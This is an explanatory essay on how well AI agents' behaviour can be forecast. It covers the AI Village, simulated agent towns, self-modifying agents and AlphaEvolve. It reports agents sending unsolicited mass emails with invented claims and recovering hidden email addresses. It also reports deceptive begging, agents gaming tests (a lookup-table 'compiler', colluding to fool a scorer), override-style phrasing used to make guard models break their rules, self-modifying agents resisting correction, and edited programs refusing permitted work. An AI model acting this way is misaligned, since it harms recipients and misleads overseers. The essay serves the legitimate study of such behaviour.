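The subjects changed from week to week, partly because of the staff's opening messages. In October the staff asked the agents not to make documents, spreadsheets or bug reports, because they had already produced so many, and suggested that they not all pick the same goal. In December the staff asked for something entirely new and mentioned emptying the inbox as a side project, which GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 made their main project. In February the staff announced the retirement of the village's longest-serving agent, and the agents spent much of that week on the village's history. Their work included a handbook, a log of 487 events and 52 essays by one agent on the problems of working together.

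Some habits survived these changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro catalogued supposed bugs in August and again in December, even though the staff had explained in October that the bugs were the agents' own mistakes. In the October week, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a policy document and a history of the village despite the request not to write documents. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, an outside observer, describes the same tendencies in 2026, when 27 agents were running for eight hours a day. It reports that agents write exhaustive records they seldom reopen and keep adding to plans until the plans collapse. In five minutes, a proposed scavenger hunt grew to include buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a schedule covering 24 time zones.

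Opus 4.1's behavior in the village is a direct test of Szeider's claim, because all three of the model's runs in his experiment were reflections on its own nature. In the village, it spent the free week in August on Sudoku puzzles and part of October comparing online courses. But a later model, Opus 4.5, chose to write to people about AI consciousness in December. Tekofsky warns that the village has only one copy of each model, with one set of memories, so nobody can tell whether a habit comes from the model or from that copy's past.

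### Random acts of kindness

On 22 December 2025 the staff asked ten agents to spend the week performing "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as possible. They wanted the acts to reach a variety of people, and would count an act only if its recipient confirmed that they appreciated it (AI Digest, *Do random acts of kindness!*, 2025). The goal was therefore broad, more acts were always better within the week, and the staff had supplied a sensible measure.

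According to the machine-written account, the agents mostly sent thank-you emails to programmers, researchers and teachers. They counted each email as a verified act once they had checked that it was sent, whether or not the recipient appreciated it. By Christmas Day they had counted 157, and the account mentions one confirmed positive response. One agent also found a way to recover email addresses that programmers had hidden on their GitHub profiles. The programmers Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum asked for the emails to stop. Tekofsky confirms in her own report that some people saw the messages as spam, and that the staff then told agents not to contact people unprompted.

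Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, also received an email, on Christmas Day. The programmer Simon Willison traced it to the village, whose website lets anyone replay the agents' actions. Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, acknowledged in a reply quoted by Gizmodo that Pike had "a strong negative experience".

Before the week began, it was already likely that the agents would attempt a mass mailing. During two earlier goals, reducing poverty and promoting a puzzle game, Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails. Tekofsky reports that most of these contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities, and that only dozens reached a real address. Email took little effort, the agents already knew how to send it, and the new goal rewarded quantity. After the staff banned unsolicited messages, the agents wrote a field guide to kindness with consent, which their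 past behavior also made likely.

### The same world under different models

In simulations reported in May 2026, Emergence AI, a company that builds software agents, kept the environment the same and changed the language model behind the agents. It placed ten agents in a virtual town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. Agents could talk, trade, vote on laws, steal, fight and burn down buildings, although the rules forbade theft, violence, arson and deception. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it.

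*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five versions of the town, each lasting 15 days. Four versions each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture of those four models. The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* and a news report, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026).

| Model behind the agents | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
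|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within about four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 |

The company ran each version "several times", without giving a number, and reports one representative run of each. It says the broad outcome was the same every time but the figures varied. Its publications also give different counts of violations in the mixed town, 237 in the paper and 352 elsewhere. Akkil and colleagues used cheaper models rather than each company's best, and make no statistical claim about which model is safest.

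The town run by Claude had no theft or arson, but it had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, agents begged others for credits and claimed to have none when the town's ledger showed that they had some. A forecast of good behavior based on the low crime count would have missed this.

The mixed town also suggests that behaviour is not a fixed trait of the model. Violations made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions when they lived only with each other, but 0.4% when they lived with other models. The two Claude agents committed three crimes in the mixed town, though Claude agents had committed none in their own town. Agents running on the same model also behaved very differently within the mixed town. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations, while a third, Anchor, committed three. Some of that gap could be due to the agents' different roles or to chance, since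 this was a single run.

The towns had clearly separated within a week. Akkil and colleagues suggest that early records could therefore help forecast how a long run will end, but they haven't yet tested this on new runs.

### What an observer could have forecast

Knowing the model helps predict an agent's theme if nothing else changes. Someone who guessed "project" for each of Szeider's 18 runs would be right seven times. Someone who guessed each run's theme from the same model's other two runs, tossing a coin when those disagreed, would be right about 11 times on average. The advantage shrinks in new surroundings, as it did for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1. A forecaster would then do better to read the opening message and look at what the agent has to work on.

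Style is easier to predict. Agents given a computer and no task have tended to produce text and code about whatever is most readily available, usually summaries, dashboards, logs and guides. This is consistent with other researchers' finding that models give similar answers to open requests. By December, anyone who had watched Gemini since August could have predicted even the bug reports.

Single acts are much harder to predict. Nobody could reasonably have foreseen negative pheromones, or which agent would write to Rob Pike. The Gemini agent in Szeider's experiment wrongly predicted its own next act, even though it had chosen the act and had spent seven cycles building a model of itself.

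Side effects on other people fall in between. Tekofsky writes that the village's staff could have foreseen all of these problems, but that their severity and form are hard to predict. A forecaster who looked only at the agents would have seen polite thank-you notes. To foresee the complaints, they would have had to consider how people would react to the agents sending a hundred or more of them. The staff had taken a partial precaution by requiring each recipient's confirmation, but an agent could send its next email before anyone had answered the last.

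## Agents that modify themselves

Omohundro expected a capable agent to protect its goal whenever it rewrites itself, because a later version with a different goal would do things that the current version rates poorly. Even if the goal stays the same, earlier predictions of how the agent will pursue it may no longer hold. A chess program might rewrite itself a hundred times and still try to win, but play openings that nobody has seen. Theorists have worked out when the goal would survive these rewrites, and researchers have since built language-model agents that edit their own code.

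### When an agent keeps its goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) stated Omohundro's argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for cases where it fails. In one example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its utility is the reward, between 0 and 1, that it receives after each move. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it calculates the value of doing so.

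Suppose good play earns 0.6 a move on average, while an agent whose utility is always 1 plays carelessly and earns 0.1. Suppose also that each move counts 90% as much as the one before, so an endless series of moves worth 1 each totals 10. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three types of agent, which would value the choice as follows.

| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to score future moves | Version it expects to choose them | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it |
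|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present version | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The future version | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it overlooks how the command would affect its own later choices, so it might replace its goal or damage itself by accident. The realistic agent has a reason to refuse because it foresees that its future self would play badly, and it judges that outcome by its present goal.

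Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version will also choose actions that are optimal by the original utility function. Their proof assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it and what the modifications would do. Hibbard had reached a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains from it. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties arbitrarily.

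The theorem covers the utility function but not the information that goes into it. A realistic chess agent might still alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened. An agent that counts smiles through a camera could keep its goal and still hold a photograph of smiling people in front of the lens.

Keeping a goal also has drawbacks. If the designers specified the goal wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The agent may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions typically lowers expected utility. An agent that removed its habit of exploring would become less inventive and easier to predict, like the digital population whose mutation rate evolved to zero.

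Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't make the agent's next act predictable, because many different policies can be optimal for the same goal.

### Proof before every rewrite

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a machine that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It starts with a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms describing its hardware, initial code, surroundings and utility function, which accounts for the computing resources the machine uses.

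1. The proof searcher runs many short programs that construct proofs. These programs can also write a candidate replacement for any part of the machine's software.
2. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to the replacement now would bring higher utility than leaving the software as it is.
3. Once it finds such a proof, the machine makes the switch. The replacement may include a new proof searcher.

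Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes its software only if it can prove that switching now is better than keeping the current software, which could keep searching and find a better change later. Schmidhuber therefore calls such a change globally optimal, provided that the machine's axioms are consistent. The machine can even change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is better according to the old one.

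Some rewrites would make the machine's behavior simpler and more predictable. Schmidhuber imagines an environment in which the highest reward comes from repeating one action forever, as fast as possible. The machine might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and just repeat that action.

The proofs are hard to find. In round *i* of the search, each proof-making program *w* may run for up to 2^*i* × *P*(*w*) steps, where *P*(*w*) is a probability that shrinks as the program gets longer. The whole search can take about 1/*P*(*w*) times as many steps as the successful program needs alone. For a 40-bit program with a probability of 2^−40, that factor is about a trillion. The machine could later prove that a faster searcher would be better, but it would have to use the slow searcher to find that proof.

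Some useful changes also have no proof, so the machine has to skip them. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as impractical in real-world settings.

### Trusting a successor

Suppose the machine is considering replacing its proof searcher with a cleverer one. By Vinge's Principle, it can't predict exactly what a cleverer successor will do, so it can't check the successor's actions one at a time. It would have to reason in general terms that the successor will act only on what it has proved, that whatever it proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be good. If both versions use the same axioms, the machine has to assume that everything those axioms can prove is true.

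Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. Write □*S* for "the system can prove *S*". The theorem covers any system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic:

if the system proves □*S* → *S*, then it proves *S*.

Therefore, if a system can prove that any proof it gives of a statement would be correct, it can also prove the statement itself. If it could prove its proofs correct for every statement, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

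The theorem follows from another of Gödel's results, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose a system proves □*S* → *S*, and we add the axiom "*S* is false". The enlarged system can prove that the original one has no proof of *S*. If the original has no proof of *S*, adding "*S* is false" creates no contradiction. The enlarged system can therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. This means "*S* is false" contradicts the original axioms, so the original system proves *S*.

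An agent could give its successor a weaker set of axioms that it can vouch for. The successor would have to do the same for its own successor, so the agents would lose mathematical strength with every rewrite. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013. They used the term "tiling agents" for agents that can approve successors that share their design, as identical tiles repeat across a floor.

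The obstacle doesn't affect every rewrite. An agent doesn't need to trust its axioms in general to prove that a faster sorting routine returns the same lists as the old one. It can also skip the proof and judge a rewrite by testing how well the new version performs, as current self-modifying agents do. Testing doesn't provide the guarantee that a proof would, because it covers only the situations tested.

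### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Each agent is a program built around a language model. The agents can edit the program but not the model's weights. *Hyperagents*, a later paper with the same lead author, describes the process.

1. An archive starts with one coding agent.
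2. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have produced few working children.
3. A fixed procedure studies the parent's code and past test results, then writes an instruction about what to improve.
4. The parent follows the instruction by editing a copy of its own code.
5. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on 50 more if it does well enough.
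6. The new agent joins the archive, and the cycle repeats.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive that includes agents other than the current best, so a later agent can build on an idea that didn't help at first. Novelty search also uses an archive but has no target, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's objective is a higher benchmark score. "Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" calls the search open-ended because of how it explores, although the objective is narrow.

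After 80 rounds, success on 50 tasks used in the search had risen from 14% to 38%. On the full benchmark, where most tasks were new to the agents, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. We would expect a smaller gain on unfamiliar tasks when a search selects agents by a proxy such as their scores, because some high scorers were lucky or had adapted to the search tasks. An agent may also raise its score without getting better at the work. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues hid the final test tasks from their agents, but acknowledge that this doesn't stop an agent from gaming the tasks it trains on.

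### Hyperagents and the problem with poetry

The Darwin Gödel Machine can become better at improving itself because editing its own code is a programming task, and the benchmark tests programming skill. This may not hold for other kinds of benchmark. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give the example of an agent that becomes better at writing poetry but not necessarily at rewriting its own code.

A hyperagent combines a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own part of it. In the first version, the task agent only passes each task to a language model and returns the answer. The meta agent receives the locations of the code and earlier results, the number of rounds remaining, and an instruction to change any part of the program.

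The researchers ran the system for 100 rounds on two tasks at once. It had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper and write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the agents wrote rewards to make the robot walk forward, but in the final test they had to write one that would make it raise its torso as high as possible. The scores below are medians of five runs.

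| System | Predicting acceptance | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the hyperagent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these jobs | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 exaggerates the improvement. The first version scored 0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the right one. The hyperagents' advantage over the hand-adapted system could also be due to chance, but the hyperagents had no human adaptation.

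The full hyperagents were more inventive in the robot test, where the task was to raise a robot's torso. They almost always wrote rewards that taught the robot to jump, while the hand-adapted system often got no further than the easy solution of making it stand tall. The hyperagents' goal was no broader than the other system's, so the difference came from how they had learned to search.

To test whether the agents had become better at improving agents, the researchers moved them to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader.

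| What the researchers carried over from the earlier jobs | Gain in grading accuracy after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| The task agent only | 0.100 |
| The meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which is good evidence that the system had improved its method of improvement. But the advantage was mostly a head start. When the researchers let the meta agents keep changing and ran the system for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance.

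The hyperagents wrote themselves a tool that recorded scores over time and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one run, a hyperagent noted in its memory that a change had gone too far. The latest version accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy had dropped to 52%. In the next entry, the hyperagent described stricter rules and set a target of 62–64%. Score-keeping and memory help with almost any long task, so a forecaster could reasonably have predicted these tools. Anyone reading the notes could also learn what the next version was supposed to do before it ran.

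### Shortcuts that outlast their tests

An agent that passes all its tests can still become unsafe if an edit it made to itself depends on a fact about the world that later changes. Researchers call harmful drift in self-improving agents "misevolution". *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found insecure reuse of tools, worsening memory and shifts in behaviour. The paper's own experiments examine why a failure persists after a test has exposed it.

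In these experiments, a language model repeatedly edits a small program that must have permission for everything it does. The model has to cut the program's running costs or make its code clearer, without breaking the rules. One way to save money is to store the result of a permission check and repeat the check only when the version of the user's digital token changes.

Suppose the service later allows one person to delegate permission to another. If the first person loses permission, the second should lose it too, but the second person's token stays the same. The original program stops when it should because it checks permission every time, but the edited program continues.

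Three language models produced 72 histories of edits to programs that had to pass full tests. After four generations, the researchers introduced new permission rules. Under these rules, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to refuse work that the rules allowed, while Qwen3 Coder's programs and all the unedited originals remained correct. The test results alone would not have predicted these failures, but knowing which model had edited a program would have helped considerably.

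The researchers then combined the Darwin Gödel Machine's functions for choosing parents and updating its archive with OpenEvolve, another system that searches for better programs. They again changed the rules partway through. One version of the system kept ranking programs by their old scores, while the other retested the stored programs. The researchers also checked the selected programs on tests that the system had never used.

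| After 60 edits in each of 48 histories | Old scores | Refreshed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Selected program unsafe on the main tests | 22 | 0 |
| Selected program fully correct on the main tests | 7 | 48 |
| Selected program unsafe on the separate tests | 25 | 3 |

In all 22 unsafe histories, the archive already contained a correct program, but outdated scores kept the unsafe one in first place, even after 100 edits. Refreshing the scores fixed this on the main tests. The three remaining failures show that the accuracy of new scores still depends on the quality of the tests.

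Rejecting bad edits isn't enough either. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 failing programs to repair, with two attempts at each. In 14 cases both attempts failed. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while going back to the original program made all 14 safe. Going back works only if the original meets the current rules. If the rules change and invalidate every stored program, the system has to pause until it has a working repair.

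Self-modification remained beneficial with these precautions. With full testing, or with a return to an earlier program that passed current tests, the main experiments ended with fully correct programs that cost over 43% less to run, not counting the cost of testing. The 22 failures in 24 show that an agent can become unsafe without any change to its goal, but they don't estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose rule changes that would defeat a stored answer.

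### How much a good test score can guarantee

Even if the world stays the same, a self-modifying agent can become so flexible that success on past data no longer predicts success on new cases. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) illustrates this with a program that labels points on a line as positive or negative, using the sign of a polynomial. For example, *x*² − 1 is negative between −1 and 1 and positive outside that range. A polynomial of degree *d* can switch sign up to *d* times, so one of degree 9 can reproduce any labelling of ten points, even one chosen by coin toss. A perfect score on those ten points would then be no evidence that the program can label an eleventh correctly.

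The VC dimension of a set of predictors, a standard measure of capacity, is the largest number of points for which the set can reproduce every possible labelling. For polynomials of degree *d* on a line, it is *d* + 1. If a self-modifying program raises the degree whenever doing so improves its score, each step can look sensible while its capacity grows without limit.

The theorem concerns all the predictors that the agent could reach through edits its own rule would approve. This reachable set is learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough wherever the data come from. Wang and his co-authors prove that

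the reachable set is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

Limiting the capacity of each version of an agent doesn't necessarily limit the capacity of the agent as a whole. A version that can make only one fixed set of predictions has a capacity of 0, but an agent that can move among infinitely many such versions may be able to reproduce any labels.

The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source and that the training and validation sets are separate. It covers one kind of change at a time, such as changes to the set of predictors, with the rest of the agent fixed. An agent acting in the world often breaks these assumptions because its actions affect what it sees next.

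Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a rule with two gates. An edit has to stay within a set of predictors whose capacity is at most *K*, which the designers fix before looking at the validation examples. It also has to reduce the error on those examples by at least 2ε + τ. Here τ is a safety margin, and ε allows for luck. Apart from a constant factor,

ε = √((*K* + ln(1/δ)) / *n*),

where *n* is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance that this allowance is too small. With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05, a margin of one percentage point and a constant of 1, the requirement depends on the cap as follows.

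| Cap on capacity | Fall in error that an edit must show |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2 percentage points |
| 100 | 21.3 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 64.3 percentage points |

The more freedom an agent has to change itself, the stronger the evidence it needs for each change. At a cap of 1,000, an agent that is wrong half the time could never pass. Requiring each edit to reduce the error by a minimum margin also limits the number of edits. If the error starts at 30% and the lowest possible error is 10%, a margin of one percentage point allows at most 20 edits.

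These are worst-case results. Wang and his co-authors accept that large neural networks often predict well despite having far more capacity than such formulas seem to allow. An agent with an unlimited reachable set may still do well on new tasks, but its past scores can't guarantee it. The rule also fails if the agent can rewrite the gates, so someone has to protect them or apply the same limit to any change in them.

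This is the best theoretical support for the idea that forecasts stop being reliable when an agent modifies itself, at least for forecasts of its performance. The support depends on how much the agent can change, and it applies equally to agents with broad and narrow goals.

### What today's agents can't change

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides self-improvement into changes to a language model's weights and changes to its scaffold, the surrounding system of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. It describes scaffold changes as usually faster and easier to reverse. The Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents change only the scaffold.

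ELITE, a more recent system described by Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, searches for improvements without using a benchmark. A coding agent looks for weaknesses in its own program and proposes several improvements. It builds each one separately from the same parent, compares the resulting code, and combines the parts that fit together. The new agent replaces its parent if it passes automatic checks that the program runs and its basic functions work, but these checks don't measure how well it writes software.

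Ren, Rong and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and a related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, on 60 software tasks.

| Agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Before self-improvement | 60.0% |
| ELITE | 85.6% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% |

The three improved agents' scores differ by less than two tasks. Different ways of searching led to similar results, perhaps because all three agents relied on a language model that they couldn't change. ELITE finished its search almost nine times as fast as the Darwin Gödel Machine. ELITE's performance collapsed when the researchers removed the automatic checks, so it still depended on some fixed standard.

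| System | What it can rewrite | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (theory only) | All its software, and its utility function if it can prove a benefit | The initial requirement of proof, until the machine proves that another rule is better |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's program | Language model, method of writing instructions, choice of parents, benchmark |
| Hyperagents | The task agent's program and the method of improvement | Language model, tasks, tests, and choice of parents in the main experiments |
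| ELITE | The coding agent's program | Language model and automatic checks |

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also let hyperagents change how the system chooses parents, and they consider the results promising. They don't claim that any of their experiments shows unlimited or accelerating improvement.

Older systems also depended on an outside standard. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980, could rewrite its own rules of thumb for solving problems. But Ren, Chen and colleagues recount that its success relied heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

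Today's self-modifying agents are easier to predict because their benchmark and language model are fixed. Someone who knows the benchmark can predict which score will rise, and someone who knows the language model has some idea of the edits it will propose. For programming, people can write tests that roughly match what they want, but an agent that has to make people happy would need another way to judge its edits, such as users' ratings. It could then carry a habit of flattery from one version of itself to the next.

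## How the form and wording of a goal change behaviour

If an agent's inventiveness comes from having a broad goal, an agent with an exact goal should rarely surprise anyone. Mathematics is a good place to test this because a short program can often score a proposed answer exactly.

### Exact goals in mathematics

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical objects that score highly on a given measure. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems.

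1. People supply a few simple programs, some advice and a separate program that does the scoring.
2. A language model rewrites some of the better programs.
3. The scoring program runs each new version and gives it a number.
4. The versions with the highest numbers become the parents of the next round.

The evolving programs usually searched for answers rather than giving them directly. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model could therefore start a search that tested millions of candidates with little compute.

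Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of 67 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short on the other eight.

One of the improvements was on the problem of choosing as many points as possible from a 64 by 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found a set of 110 and guessed that 112 was possible, but many months of attempts had failed to produce one. AlphaEvolve found a set of 112 in a few days, after the team told it that the best sets were probably almost symmetrical, with most points near the edge. AlphaEvolve also searched for the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes. It found one with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.74 and 1.77 for two earlier designs.

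Sometimes the most interesting part of a result was something the score didn't measure. Mathematicians wanted pairs of orderings, like two ways of shuffling a deck of cards, that maximised a certain measure of complexity. AlphaEvolve wrote a program of about 50 lines, which shrank to about five when the number of cards was a power of 2. When the mathematicians studied the short version, they found that the orderings lying between the two formed a cube in many dimensions. They hadn't asked for this structure, and nobody had known it was there, although people had studied these objects for decades.

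Google DeepMind (2026), describing its own product, also claims that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into its next generation of AI chips.

The mathematical results were new and useful, and some surprised experts, so they meet Boden's standard for creativity even though each goal was a single number. A forecaster could predict that the number would rise but not which mathematical object would raise it. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

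### When the score has a flaw

The same search also found mistakes in the scoring programs. In one problem, the goal was to find the fewest triangles a network can contain for a given number of connections. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 networks, which the scoring program plotted as points and joined with straight lines. A smaller area under the lines meant a better score. But the true boundary bulges upwards between some of its points, so a straight line can pass below it, through values that no network can reach. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of the bulge as possible and scored better than the true optimum. The researchers hadn't told it what problem it was solving, so it had no way to detect that this score was impossible. When they replaced the straight lines with lines that stay within proven limits, the search approached the correct answer.

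In a guessing game, the evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. They could ask simple questions of a cheap language model that had access to the function but had instructions never to reveal it. The best programs found questions that led the model to repeat the function in its reply.

A logic puzzle produced the longest series of such tricks. Three guards stand in front of doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about the prize behind door A. The program may ask two yes-or-no questions before it opens a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

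AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that guarantees $110 if the guards follow their rules. It averaged only $83, because the models playing the guards mishandled questions of the form "If I asked you this, would you say yes?"

| Wording of the question | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Standard version of the correct question | $83 |
| Same question, phrased to be easier to follow | $93 to $94 |
| Request for an "objective fact-check" | $96 |
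| Request to answer as the truthful guard would | $98 |
| Claim that a system error requires the guard to be truthful | $103 |
| Claim that an override has suspended the guard's personality | $110 |

AlphaEvolve found the kind of clever question the puzzle was meant to elicit, but then abandoned it for a trick because the score measured money and the guards were unreliable. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to three more problems, the mathematician still has to design a score that reflects the intended mathematics.

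### Passing the tests without doing the job

Software engineers often state a goal as both a written specification and a set of automated tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when coding agents receive both but can check their work only against the tests.

The benchmark has 30 tasks, from a small data-reading program of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. In each task, the agent sees tests that check one feature at a time. The researchers keep back another set that combines the same features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might require both in one query. The specification already demands these combinations, and for every task the researchers have a program that passes both sets. They define

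gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The agents ran on current commercial and open models. Nearly all of them passed almost all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. In one comparison, agents using Claude Code under each of three search methods scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero.

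Larger tasks had the worst gaps. The gap that only one run in ten exceeded grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. But length explains only about a fifth of the variation, so task size is a fairly poor predictor of the gap in any single run.

In the most extreme case, the agent was supposed to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the correct outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search method discarded the real compiler because it scored lower on the visible tests.

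Zhao and colleagues count any gap between visible and hidden test results as gaming, which is a broad use of the term. They report that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces failed to work together, a mistake an inexperienced programmer might make without trying to fool anybody. Because of this flaw, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

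An experiment with better tests partly supports this milder reading. The researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the hidden set unchanged. The gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been able to do the work but had no reason to. The gap for the C compiler rose by 25 points, and the gap on several other tasks barely changed, probably because the combinations were hard to program.

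These agents at least stayed inside their task. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that agents in a scored security test had gone far outside it and had worked together for days on ways to make the scorer accept cheats. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the investigation.

### Bounded targets

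A designer can respond to such failures by changing the form of the goal, most simply by specifying how much is enough. If Wiener's bottle factory had a target of 10,000 bottles, making more would not improve its score, so nothing in the goal would favour continuing production until the owner went bankrupt.

A bounded target can still give an agent endless work if the agent maximises its *probability* of reaching the target. Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores 0, and after counting the bottles the agent assigns a 99% probability to there being 10,000. A recount that would raise this to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the expected score, so the agent recounts. It may then buy a better counting machine, and then guard the warehouse. Bostrom raised this objection using the example of a paperclip maker with a fixed quota. The designer can add a penalty for further effort, and a penalty of 0.01 per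 recount would stop this agent from recounting. But the penalty has to cover every kind of effort, including kinds the designer hasn't thought of.

A bound also ends the search once a result meets it. If the target in the grid problem had been to match the old record of 110 points, AlphaEvolve could have stopped there instead of continuing to 112.

### Quantilizers

A designer can also limit how hard an agent optimises. In the mid-2010s Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same job. It ranks them by expected score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, weighted by how common each ordinarily is.

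If an act ordinarily has probability *p*, a quantilizer chooses it with probability at most

*p* / *q*.

With *q* = 1%, the agent discards 99% of ordinary behaviour, measured by probability, and makes everything left 100 times as likely. An act that ordinarily has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen therefore has at most a 1% chance, however high its score. A maximiser would always choose that act if it scored highest.

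The next table assumes that the scores of ordinary acts follow a bell curve.

| Fraction kept | Average score, in standard deviations above an ordinary act | Highest chance of a 1-in-10,000 act |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 4.0 | 100% |

Moving from the last row to the middle one lowers the agent's score only slightly and makes it much less likely to take a freak option. By the same reasoning, the quantilizer causes at most 1/*q* times as much harm on average as ordinary acts do, even if nobody can say which acts are harmful.

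The guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary distribution is. If 1% of ordinary acts are harmful and those acts score highest, they make up the entire top 1%. Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. An agent with a 1% chance of a disastrous act in each of 100 independent decisions has a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

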